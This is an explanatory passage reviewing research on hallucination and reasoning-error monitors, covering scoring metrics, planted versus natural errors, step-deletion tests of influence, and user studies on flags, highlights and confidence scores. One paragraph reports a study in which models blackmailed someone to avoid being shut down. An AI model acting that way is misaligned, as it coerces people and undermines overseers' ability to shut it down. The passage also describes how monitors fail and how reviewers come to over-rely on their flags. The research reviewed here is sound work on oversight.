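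Experts can disagree about where a mathematical solution goes wrong, even when the problem has a definite right answer. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators with doctoral-level training to find the first wrong step in each solution, using a reference solution for comparison. They kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed, and they discarded about 30%. Among the olympiad-level solutions they kept from one source, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the sound ones but only 48% of the flawed ones. A monitor in use will also process solutions like those the researchers discarded.

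### Measuring location and delay

For the next examples, suppose the Hubble trace has three steps:

1. The question asks for the years from the launch to 2025.
2. Hubble was launched in 1992.
3. 2025 − 1992 = 33.

A detector highlights three words in step 2, "launched in 1992". One annotator has marked only the year, and another has marked the whole sentence. Span overlap compares the detector's highlighted words with the words an annotator marked, usually using F1 and intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of words marked by both the detector and the annotator, divided by the number marked by at least one of them.

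| Annotator's mark | Precision | Recall | F1 | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1992" | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "Hubble was launched in 1992" | 1 | 3/5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The annotators agree about the error, but the detector's score depends on whose label is used. An exact-match rule would give the detector no credit with either label. A rule that accepts any overlap would give it full credit with both, but would also give full credit to a highlight over the whole trace.

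Larger units reduce the problem. In Huang and Lane's comparison, GPT-5-mini's average F1 was 0.50 on words and 0.69 on sentences. The passages it marked often had boundaries far from the annotators'. When it marked too much, the excess averaged 23 words, so a reviewer would have had to read roughly one extra sentence.

ProcessBench uses exact first-error match, which counts a flag as correct only if it falls on the first wrong step. A flag on step 2 is therefore correct, while a flag on step 3 scores zero, the same as a flag fifty steps away, even though step 3 contains the false year and would lead most reviewers straight to the mistake.

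Detection delay is the number of steps from the error to the first alarm. Researchers differ on how much delay to allow. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tracks quality measures over long dialogues, counts any alarm within 33 turns after a change as a detection. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring household tasks, gives credit only for an alarm at the step where the error occurs and counts a later alarm as false.

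| First alarm | Delay | Exact first-error match | Window of 33 turns | Error step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | −1 | Wrong | False alarm | False alarm |
| Step 2 | 0 | Right | Detection | Detection |
| Step 3 | 1 | Wrong | Detection | False alarm |
| Never | None | Wrong | Miss | Miss |

The strict rule suits a monitor that has to stop an irreversible action. For a person who reads the answer at the end, an alarm at step 3 is still in time. An average delay can also mislead if the share of missed errors isn't reported with it. For example, a monitor that catches two of ten errors immediately and misses the other eight has an average delay of zero if the average includes only the caught errors. Lu and colleagues' detection lag avoids this problem because it includes missed errors.

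### From planted errors to natural ones

Researchers often plant errors in sound text so that they know exactly where each one is. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors trained on planted errors also find the errors people make on their own. They used a language model to rewrite sentences in human reviews of machine-learning papers so that a number, an attribution or a comparison no longer matched the paper, and then trained open models to find the changes.

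When Qwen3-32B was trained on one conference's reviews and tested on another's, it flagged 85% of the reviews with planted errors, and 87% of its flags were right. Its exact-match F1 for locating the altered phrases was 0.87, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5.2 without this training.

For the natural test, two experts checked 1,161 real reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference against the papers and found 20 hallucinations. They did not see any detector's output, so the detectors could not influence which errors they found.

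| Detector | Found, out of 20 | Sound reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 14 | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 16 | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 19 | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, after training | 20 | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt only | 17 | 0.3% |

After training on planted errors, both models found more real errors and raised fewer false alarms. But the trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews to find the 20 real errors, so only 7% of its flags were right, compared with 87% on planted errors. Most of that drop is because real errors are rare. Even with the same recall and false-positive rate as on the planted set, only about 10% of its flags would have been right. The rest is because it wrongly flagged 22% of sound reviews, up from about 13% on the planted set. About 17 of Claude Opus 4.7's roughly 20 flags were right, so it would save a reviewer far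 more work, though it missed three errors.

The perfect recall is uncertain because the test included so few errors. A detector that finds 86% of errors in the long run would find 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. In a separate check, Lin and colleagues inspected 200 of the trained detector's flags on a larger set of real reviews, and 11 were valid. Some of the false flags marked sentences where a reviewer quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

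The natural test covered whole reviews, so it does not show whether the detector would highlight the right words in real errors. Peer reviews also differ from reasoning traces. A team could run the same kind of test on its own model by having experts read a few hundred unaltered traces before seeing any flags. If errors are as rare as they were in the natural test, that many traces would contain only a handful of errors, and the team would need more traces.

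### Whether a flagged step affects the answer

A monitor may correctly flag a step that didn't affect the model's answer. To test whether the step mattered, a team can delete it, correct it, or have the model write it again, and then let the model continue to a new answer. The team has to compare many runs because the model chooses its words partly at random.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for every sentence in 20 traces from a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one right and one wrong trace for each. From each sentence they ran the model 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. In the second group, they kept only runs where the model's new sentence had a different meaning. The measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler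 divergence between the two sets of answers:

importance = Σ p(answer without the sentence) × ln[p(answer without it) / p(answer with it)]

The sum covers every possible answer, and it is zero when the sentence makes no difference. Suppose 90 of 100 runs with "Hubble was launched in 1992" give 33 and the other 10 give 35. In 100 runs without that sentence, 10 give 33 and 90 give 35. The importance is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. If 85 of the runs without the sentence still gave 33, the importance would be about 0.01.

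This number measures the size of an effect but not its direction. A sentence that moved the model from 33 to 35 would also score 1.76, so to test a flag, a team should also compare the share of right answers in the two groups.

In the 20 traces, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt had more influence on average than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation. When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the most influence. These results are compatible because a model that has settled on a plan will usually redo a deleted calculation, so deleting it changes little, but a model forced to answer immediately cannot redo it. Fact-checkers and arithmetic checkers therefore tend to flag the kinds of sentence that had less influence in the first test, although a false fact may matter more than an average one.

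The traces averaged 144 sentences, so running 100 continuations from each sentence would take about 14,400 per trace. That is far too slow for live use, but a team testing a monitor needs to rerun only the flagged steps.

Deleting a sentence may not remove the idea, because models often restate it later in the trace, as Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches*. They counted how many resamples it took before the idea no longer reappeared, and measured its influence only in runs without it. In a scenario where models blackmailed someone to avoid being shut down, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four resamples and had almost no effect on the decision, although a reader would probably have taken them for the motive.

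Corrections by hand can also mislead. In the same scenario, sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted to discourage blackmail had effects close to zero, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. If someone changes "1992" to "1990" and the answer stays at 33, the model may have disregarded the edit. A better test is to resample the step until the model itself writes 1990, though a model that has learned the wrong date may never do so.

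An influence can also be spread across so many steps that testing them one at a time misses it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. Deleting one sentence at a time from such a trace could make it seem that no sentence affected the answer.

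### A cheaper measure of influence

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe a method called AttriCoT that needs no new continuations. It deletes one sentence of the prompt or trace at a time and has the model recalculate the probability of the text that remains. For each later step, it then fits a simple formula:

average log probability of the step = constant + sum of the importance of each earlier sentence that is present

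Suppose the tokens in "2025 − 1992 = 33" have an average log probability of −0.3 with the date step and −2.3 without it. The date step's importance to the subtraction is the difference, about 2. Scoring a whole trace this way takes about one pass through the model per sentence, or roughly 150 passes for a trace of 144 sentences.

To test the importance scores, the researchers deleted the top-ranked sentences for each step, up to 20% of the earlier text, and recorded how far the step's log probability fell. A larger area under the curve of these drops means the ranking picked out text the model relied on. The researchers tested four reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters on five datasets of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge.

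The closest competitor was a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks the model's attention to one sentence and measures how its later predictions change. AttriCoT had the larger area in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. It led the better version of that method by 3% to 19% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the two were nearly equal on logic puzzles. The test is somewhat biased towards AttriCoT, because AttriCoT and the test both measure the fall in log probability after a deletion.

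AttriCoT's lead was much larger over rankings made by asking a language model which sentences mattered. On GSM8K, its area was 1.4 to 2.3 times that of the best such ranking. A monitor that uses a language model to identify the influential steps should therefore test its claims by deleting those steps.

AttriCoT measures how strongly the existing text depended on a step, but it does not show whether a different date would have led to a different answer. A correct date would be just as important to the subtraction as a wrong one.

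### False but harmless, true but influential

Zheng and colleagues looked at solutions that reached the right answer and found a wrong step in 3.5% of them for school problems and 51.8% for the hardest set of competition problems. If the Hubble trace had the right year but said that the shuttle Atlantis carried the telescope (it was Discovery), the answer would still be 35. A flag on "Atlantis" would be correct, but deleting the sentence would not change the answer.

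The opposite case appears in one of Bogdan and colleagues' examples, where the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The trace begins with two true observations, that the number has five digits and that four binary digits can represent each of them. These lead the model towards 20, but the right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. A monitor would still be wrong to flag either observation as false.

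A deletion test can help a reviewer with limited time decide which flags to check first, starting with the steps that would change the answer. It can't show whether a flag is correct. A reviewer who plans to reuse the reasoning, in a proof or a report for example, also needs to correct the errors that don't change the answer.

### Whether a highlight explains the detector's score

Removing the highlighted words from the trace and rerunning the detector tests a different claim, that those words raised the detector's score. Suppose a monitor gives "Hubble was launched in 1992" a score of 0.9 and highlights the year. If replacing "1992" with "that year" lowers the score to 0.2, the highlight correctly shows what the detector responded to. If the score falls only to 0.85, most of it came from something other than the year.

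Replacing "1992" with "1990" gives more information. If the score stays at 0.9, the detector responds to years in general, whether or not they are right. The highlight would then accurately show what the detector responds to, but the detector would be bad at telling right years from wrong ones.

For a probe, the team has to run the language model again on the edited text, because the hidden states after the year also hold information about it. Replacing the year with "that year" is better than deleting it, because a deletion that breaks the grammar can change the score by itself. The team should also compare the result with edits to other words in the same sentence. The team can test a written reason in a similar way by removing the source it cites. If the verdict stays the same, the source was probably not the basis for it.

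### Random flags, length and wording

A monitor's results mean little without a comparison. The simplest baseline is the same number of flags, covering the same amount of text, placed at random. In a ten-step trace with one wrong step, one random flag lands on the error 10% of the time, and three random flags on different steps include it 30% of the time. Always flagging the second step is a useful extra baseline. It can do better than random placement because many first errors in Zheng and colleagues' data fall within the first few steps.

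A solution's length can also help predict whether it contains an error. On the hardest set of problems, flawed solutions averaged 8.6 steps and sound ones 7.4. A detector that tends to give long traces higher scores would do better than chance without evaluating any of the reasoning. A team can check for this by matching flawed and sound traces by length, or by testing how well the number of steps alone predicts an error.

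With planted errors, there is a particular risk that the detector learns to recognise the wording of the edits instead of the mistakes. Lin and colleagues checked for this by having two other language models plant the errors, and the trained detector's F1 changed by about two points or less. This rules out reliance on one model's habits, but a language model had still edited every altered review. A stronger control would add edits that leave the meaning unchanged, which a good detector should ignore. The HalluPeer process generated some edits of this kind but discarded them.

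### What an explanation can add to a decision

A reason can be accurate and faithful but still give the reviewer no new information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it could improve a decision. They give each outcome a payoff, such as 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, then calculate the average payoff an ideal decision-maker would get with different sets of information.

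Suppose a monitor flags 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong. Someone who knew only that 60% were wrong would do best to reject them all, making 60 correct decisions. A reviewer who reads the answers and sees the flags rejects 50, of which 40 are wrong, and accepts 50, of which 30 are right, making 70 correct decisions. The table shows what three kinds of explanation could add.

| Information, used as well as possible | Right decisions in 100 |
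|---|---|
| The reviewer's judgement, with the flag | 70 |
| The same, plus a highlight on the year in every answer | 70 |
| The same, plus sources that refute 30 errors the reviewer already rejected | 70 |
| The same, plus sources that refute 15 errors the reviewer accepted | 85 |

The second set of sources adds 15 right decisions. The first set adds none, even though all its sources are accurate, because the reviewer had already rejected those answers. If a study then found that real reviewers made 76 right decisions with the second set, they would have gained 6 of the possible 15.

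Guo and colleagues separate three quantities. The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain from all the information in each case, compared with knowing only the overall odds. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's own decisions do not already capture. The behavioural value is the change in people's results when they receive the explanation.

They also prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the verdict cannot help an ideal decision-maker, who could have worked it out alone. It can help real people only by getting them to use information they would otherwise overlook. A highlight computed from the trace is this kind of explanation, whereas a web page that gives Hubble's launch date adds information from outside the trace.

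The payoffs can reflect how serious each mistake is. In a medical example, the payoff for a biopsy is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while the payoff for skipping it is 0.5 either way. Patient records and X-rays could raise the average payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. The researchers simulated doctors' decisions by applying rules to radiology reports. None of four common types of explanation for a model's prediction added much to those decisions on its own. For a hallucination monitor, a team could give a missed error a much lower payoff than an unnecessary check.

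The researchers applied the method to two earlier experiments with people. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They did this poorly without explanations, so explanations had a lot of room to improve their accuracy. The table gives the change in accuracy for each type of explanation, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy, percentage points | Interval |
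|---|---|---|
| Highlights on words that influenced the model | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews with known labels | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Highlights on random words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

Random highlights produced most of the gain that real ones did, and the intervals overlap. Without that control, the ten-point gain would have looked like proof that the highlights showed people the right words. Most of it may have come from something else, such as closer reading or more confidence in the model.

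In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The researchers could have used the calculation to predict this before running the full study.

Guo and colleagues also tested evidence from inside a model. A language model stood in for human judges and had to decide whether a small model's training data had included toxic comments, using the features that a sparse autoencoder found most important. Three features contained nearly all the useful information. But three features raised the language model's accuracy by only two points, and five raised it by four, so it left most of that information unused.

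For a hallucination monitor, this test requires cases with reliable labels and a record of what reviewers decide without the explanation. Errors in the labels affect every value the test produces. The test also requires sorting long texts into groups of similar cases, because each exact text occurs only once and would otherwise appear to predict the answer perfectly. Guo and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which people work without explanations, then choosing the explanation that adds most to the decisions they made.

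## Whether flags and scores help reviewers find errors

An accurate flag is useful only if it changes what the reviewer does, and people don't always check more when they see one. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The participants lived in the United States, had at least an undergraduate degree and did not work in medicine. Before deciding, they could open the links in the AI's answer or search the web.

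The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The first showed only the answer. The second added a bar with an uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and drew them as a graph with a score on each. The fourth shaded each word red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

| | No scores | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
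|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Only the word shading significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI, and it raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When the AI was right, people agreed 88.6% of the time with shading and 82.7% without scores. When it was wrong, they agreed 57.3% of the time with shading and 51.7% without scores. (A table in the same paper gives a larger difference for wrong answers, 58.3% against 47.2%.) Accuracy did not improve, because the extra wrong answers people accepted offset the extra right ones. One possible reason is that people took unshaded words as safe, including false ones the model had written with confidence.

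People who saw step scores agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw no scores, but they checked less. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% without scores. They also clicked fewer links, reported as 31.8% compared with 55.7%. One interval for link clicks extends above 100%, so the link figures may be average clicks per question rather than shares of questions. One participant with step scores felt no need to verify because the AI had already "summarized all key information".

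The remaining searches were better targeted. With step scores, people searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong, close to the overall rate without scores, but on only 15.7% of those it got right. Many of the searches they skipped may therefore have been unnecessary. But the scores did not make people more accurate, and people who saw them were less confident in their own answers.

### Why the three levels are hard to compare

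The displays differed in more than their level of detail, so these results do not show that marking words causes agreement or that scoring steps discourages checking. The word shading came from token probabilities. The other two displays used the model's stated uncertainty, and the researchers then adjusted the step scores with a separate method. The scores were also drawn differently, as a bar, an interactive graph and a heat map. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method in practice. That makes the displays realistic, but a test of the level of detail alone would use one set of scores, averaged over words, steps or whole answers, and show all three in the same colours.

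The researchers removed obvious conflicts between the displays but otherwise kept scores typical of current methods, which are often too low on wrong answers. More reliable scores might have led to different behaviour. The questions also limited what checking could achieve. One participant reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

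Logging clicks and searches was still a strength of the study, because the final decision alone doesn't show whether someone ignored a flag or checked the answer and missed the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, but only six examined checking.

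### Highlights compared with a plain reminder

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) separately measured how often people followed good advice and how often they rejected bad advice. Each of the 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions right half the time.

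About 100 people saw the plain advice, and similar numbers saw each of three variations. One added a fixed reminder to verify the information. Another highlighted uncertain words, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The third gave arguments for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which answer they supported.

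The table covers logic questions where the person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column is the average of the other two, which is the share of decisions people would get right if good and bad advice were equally common.

| Display | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 63.5% |
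| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 57% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 60.5% |

Highlights seem to have made people more suspicious of the advice in general. They rejected significantly more of the bad advice but also followed less of the good advice, although the second change could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of how often people followed good advice to how often they followed bad advice, from 1.17 to 1.62.

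None of the variations significantly changed how many questions people got right. Across all groups, participants answered 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46% with the advice. If they had always sided with whichever was right, themselves or the AI, they would have reached 62%.

The reminder was the same on every answer, so it didn't indicate which advice was wrong. If it helped, it probably made people read more carefully. That benefit may not be reliable. Bo and colleagues found no such improvement on the bean task, and they warn that users can learn to ignore a constant message. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a test in which a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

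Highlights had other drawbacks. On the logic questions, people who saw highlights gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. They also spent longer on the advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. On the bean task, people fully adopted a better estimate from the AI 30% of the time with highlights and 47% of the time with plain advice.

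The highlights in the experiment marked tokens with low probability, which may only mean that the model was choosing between two suitable words, so the experiment did not test highlights that mark errors. The researchers also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so a highlight could prompt them to think again but not to look something up.

### Accurate and inaccurate highlights

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) directly compares good and poor highlights. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three short Python programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Every program contained errors, and the programmers had ten minutes for each one.

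One program had no highlights. Another had highlights on tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and the third on tokens that a programmer would probably need to change. To find the tokens for the third, the researchers had six other programmers correct each program beforehand, and highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed. The two kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code, 205 and 203 characters in total.

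Low-probability highlights often marked correct code, such as the start of a function or a new variable name, where the model had many acceptable choices. Highlights based on earlier edits mostly marked real errors.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that participants changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
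| Same tokens changed when not highlighted | – | 23.2% | 46.5% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the accurate highlights than with the low-probability ones. They also passed a larger share of tests, but with only 30 participants that difference could be due to chance. Low-probability highlights barely affected which tokens people changed, and one participant described them as noise and ignored them. Accurate highlights made people 18 percentage points more likely to change a marked token.

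These highlights came from people who had already fixed the same programs, so a working detector would rarely be this accurate. The result is closer to an upper limit on what highlights alone can do. Even so, participants passed only half of the tests, partly because 44% of them ran out of time. Some said a highlight showed them where to look but not whether to delete the code, add to it or rewrite the whole line.

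Accurate highlights could also lead people to neglect unmarked text. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that participants left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged with accurate highlights, compared with 79.3% of all tokens without highlights. However, the 79.3% figure includes the faulty tokens, which people often changed even without highlights. Excluding those tokens would probably remove most of the difference, based on a rough calculation from the published averages.

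A correct flag could lead a reviewer to stop too early. In one program, the only accurate highlight was on a single "0". Deleting the "0" made the program pass every test but left one rare case wrong. Three of the nine people who saw this highlight submitted that incomplete correction, as did five of the 21 who didn't see it. Those who saw the highlight submitted it sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 and 9.1 minutes in the other two groups. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern.

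### A flag that led people to check

Token probabilities can be useful when they mark the errors and people can easily check those errors. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 120 online workers. CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, published the work in 2025 as *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, but the figures below are from the 2023 version.

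In each of three tasks, participants used a search tool based on GPT-3 to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The researchers gave the tool the true measurements for every search except the first in the third task. That search often returned a wrong cargo figure with a low token probability. One group saw no colours, one saw low-probability figures in red, and one saw low-probability figures in red and the other figures in green.

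On the third task, 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. The improvement came largely from extra searches. Among people whose first search asked for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colours made a meaningful follow-up search, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw none.

This is good evidence that a flag can prompt useful checking, but the conditions were ideal. The red marks mostly fell on wrong figures, and a second search returned the true ones. The experiment gives little evidence about what people do when a detector often flags correct figures or marks a wrong one green. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the highlights also came from token probabilities, but participants had no quick way to check whether the highlighted text was wrong.

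### Scores that change impressions

A confidence score can change how accurate an answer seems without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, showed 5,151 people one screenshot each of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a medicine. Most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

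Participants who saw a confidence sign gave answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 when the sign showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The arbitrary sign affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects were small, and participants rated the answers but didn't make a decision or check anything.

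Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that scores are hard to use partly because people interpret them differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that." A monitor should label its score with what it measures, such as the chance that a step is wrong.

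Trust ratings are also a poor measure of whether a display works. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people gave a response higher trust ratings when any of six designs showed how factual it was than when it had no marks. Trust rose among people who had first judged the response inaccurate and fell among those who had judged it accurate. The marks may have corrected people's first impressions, but the pattern could also appear if the marks had no effect, because very low ratings tend to rise and very high ones tend to fall when people rate something again.

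### A change of layout, with no flags

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether changing only the layout of the reasoning helps people find more errors. No detector flagged or scored the reasoning. Each of 125 undergraduates reviewed ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, each four to seven steps long. Nine solutions contained a planted error, each of a different kind, and one was correct. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and named the faulty step if they thought it was wrong.

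The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four layouts. One was plain text, and the other three were interactive. Of these, one showed text one step at a time, another presented the steps as lines of simple code, and the third drew a graph that linked each value to the values used to calculate it. All three also showed the problem and a summary of its numbers in a side panel, gave each variable its own colour and let people move through the steps with buttons.

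| | Plain text | Interactive text | Code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the solution | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Named the exact faulty step | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Every interactive layout was significantly better than plain text on the first two measures. The differences in time were not significant in pairwise comparisons of the layouts, so the graph may not have saved any time. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test statistic for all three measures, which is probably a mistake, so the separate comparisons with plain text are better evidence.

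The first row is hard to interpret because nine in ten solutions were wrong. Someone who rejected every solution without reading it would be right 90% of the time, more often than any of the four groups. A layout that only made people more suspicious could therefore raise this score. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the study also provides little evidence about false alarms. The second row is more convincing because people could not identify the wrong step through suspicion alone.

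Most of the improvement may come from features other than the graph itself. Interactive text, which had the same side panel, colours and buttons, improved people's ability to name the faulty step by 13 points, compared with 19 for the graph. The three interactive layouts also did not differ significantly in how often people judged solutions correctly. A team that can't draw a reliable graph might get much of the benefit by separating the steps and keeping the question in view.

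### Why one graph helped and another did not

The step display in Villavicencio and colleagues' study was also a graph, but people who used it checked less and were no more accurate. One likely reason is that it had uncertainty scores. A low score gives a reviewer a reason to skip a step, whereas the arithmetic graph didn't show which steps were right, so students had to work that out themselves.

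Another difference is that students could check the arithmetic using only what was on the screen, while the medical questions depended on outside facts that a graph of the model's own arguments could not verify. In the Hubble trace, a graph would help a reviewer redo the subtraction but not check the launch year, and a score suggesting that "1992" is correct could discourage the reviewer from looking it up.

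Together, the studies suggest that people can come to rely on marks instead of checking for themselves, and that a structured display can make checking easier. Marks do not always replace checking, though. In the car experiment, many people checked the errors when these were marked in red and could be checked with one more search. The overall pattern is an inference from experiments with different people, tasks and displays. A direct test would show four groups the same traces, as text or as a graph and with or without scores, and record what they looked up.

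### Long traces and expert reviewers

The arithmetic solutions were much shorter than most reasoning traces. Students using the graph spent about ten seconds per step. The traces in ReasonDiag's tests averaged 90 checkable steps, which would take about 15 minutes at that pace. Large graphs can also be hard to read, as one of ReasonDiag's interviewees found. Reviewers of long traces therefore need flags to help them decide where to start, but they also have the strongest incentive to read only the flagged steps.

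Expertise may explain part of the difference between the studies. The undergraduates had all taken mathematics beyond high school and were checking problems meant for children, so they could have solved them on their own. The people who answered the medical questions lacked comparable expertise, and a doctor might use step scores differently.

Some evidence suggests that expertise helps people reject wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When both groups saw only the AI's suggested label, tutors gave the same wrong answer as the AI 66.0% of the time and online workers 75.5%. Some of them would have made the same mistakes without the AI, but a control group that saw no suggestions made them significantly less often. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on how often people followed wrong suggestions.

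Errors were also unusually common in most of these experiments. Half of the AI's answers in the medical and LSAT tasks were wrong, as were nine in ten arithmetic solutions and every Codex program. With a more reliable model, a much larger share of a monitor's flags would be false alarms. Reviewers could then learn to ignore the flags, as one programmer did with the low-probability highlights.

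## Whether reasons inform reviewers or only persuade them

A written reason gives a reviewer more to check than a coloured word or a score does, but it can also persuade someone who never checks it. The reason can defend the model's answer ("The answer is 33, because Hubble was launched in 1992") or challenge it ("Hubble was launched in 1990, so the date in step 2 is wrong"). A reviewer can be led to accept a wrong answer by a bad defence or to reject a right one by a bad challenge. A monitor's rationale is a challenge, but most studies of written reasons have tested defences.

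To tell whether reasons inform people or only persuade them, a study has to measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose people accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones when they see the answers without reasons. If adding reasons raises these figures to 75% and 65%, the gap is still 10 points, so people accept more answers but are no better at telling right from wrong. If the figures become 75% and 50%, the gap has grown to 25 points and the reasons have informed them.

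### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Every question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers had an explanation, some had three links to sources, some had both, and some had neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers. Participants could open the links but could not search the web.

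| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Two of the gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. Without sources, participants rated the explanations for right and wrong answers as almost equally good justifications, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 65% to 28% for wrong answers without sources.

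Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and this difference was significant. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong and sources were available, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may reflect differences between the two groups. Even those who clicked accepted most of the wrong answers, although the sources were generally accurate.

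Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. A reader can find this kind of flaw without looking anything up. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. But the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

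### The errors that readers notice

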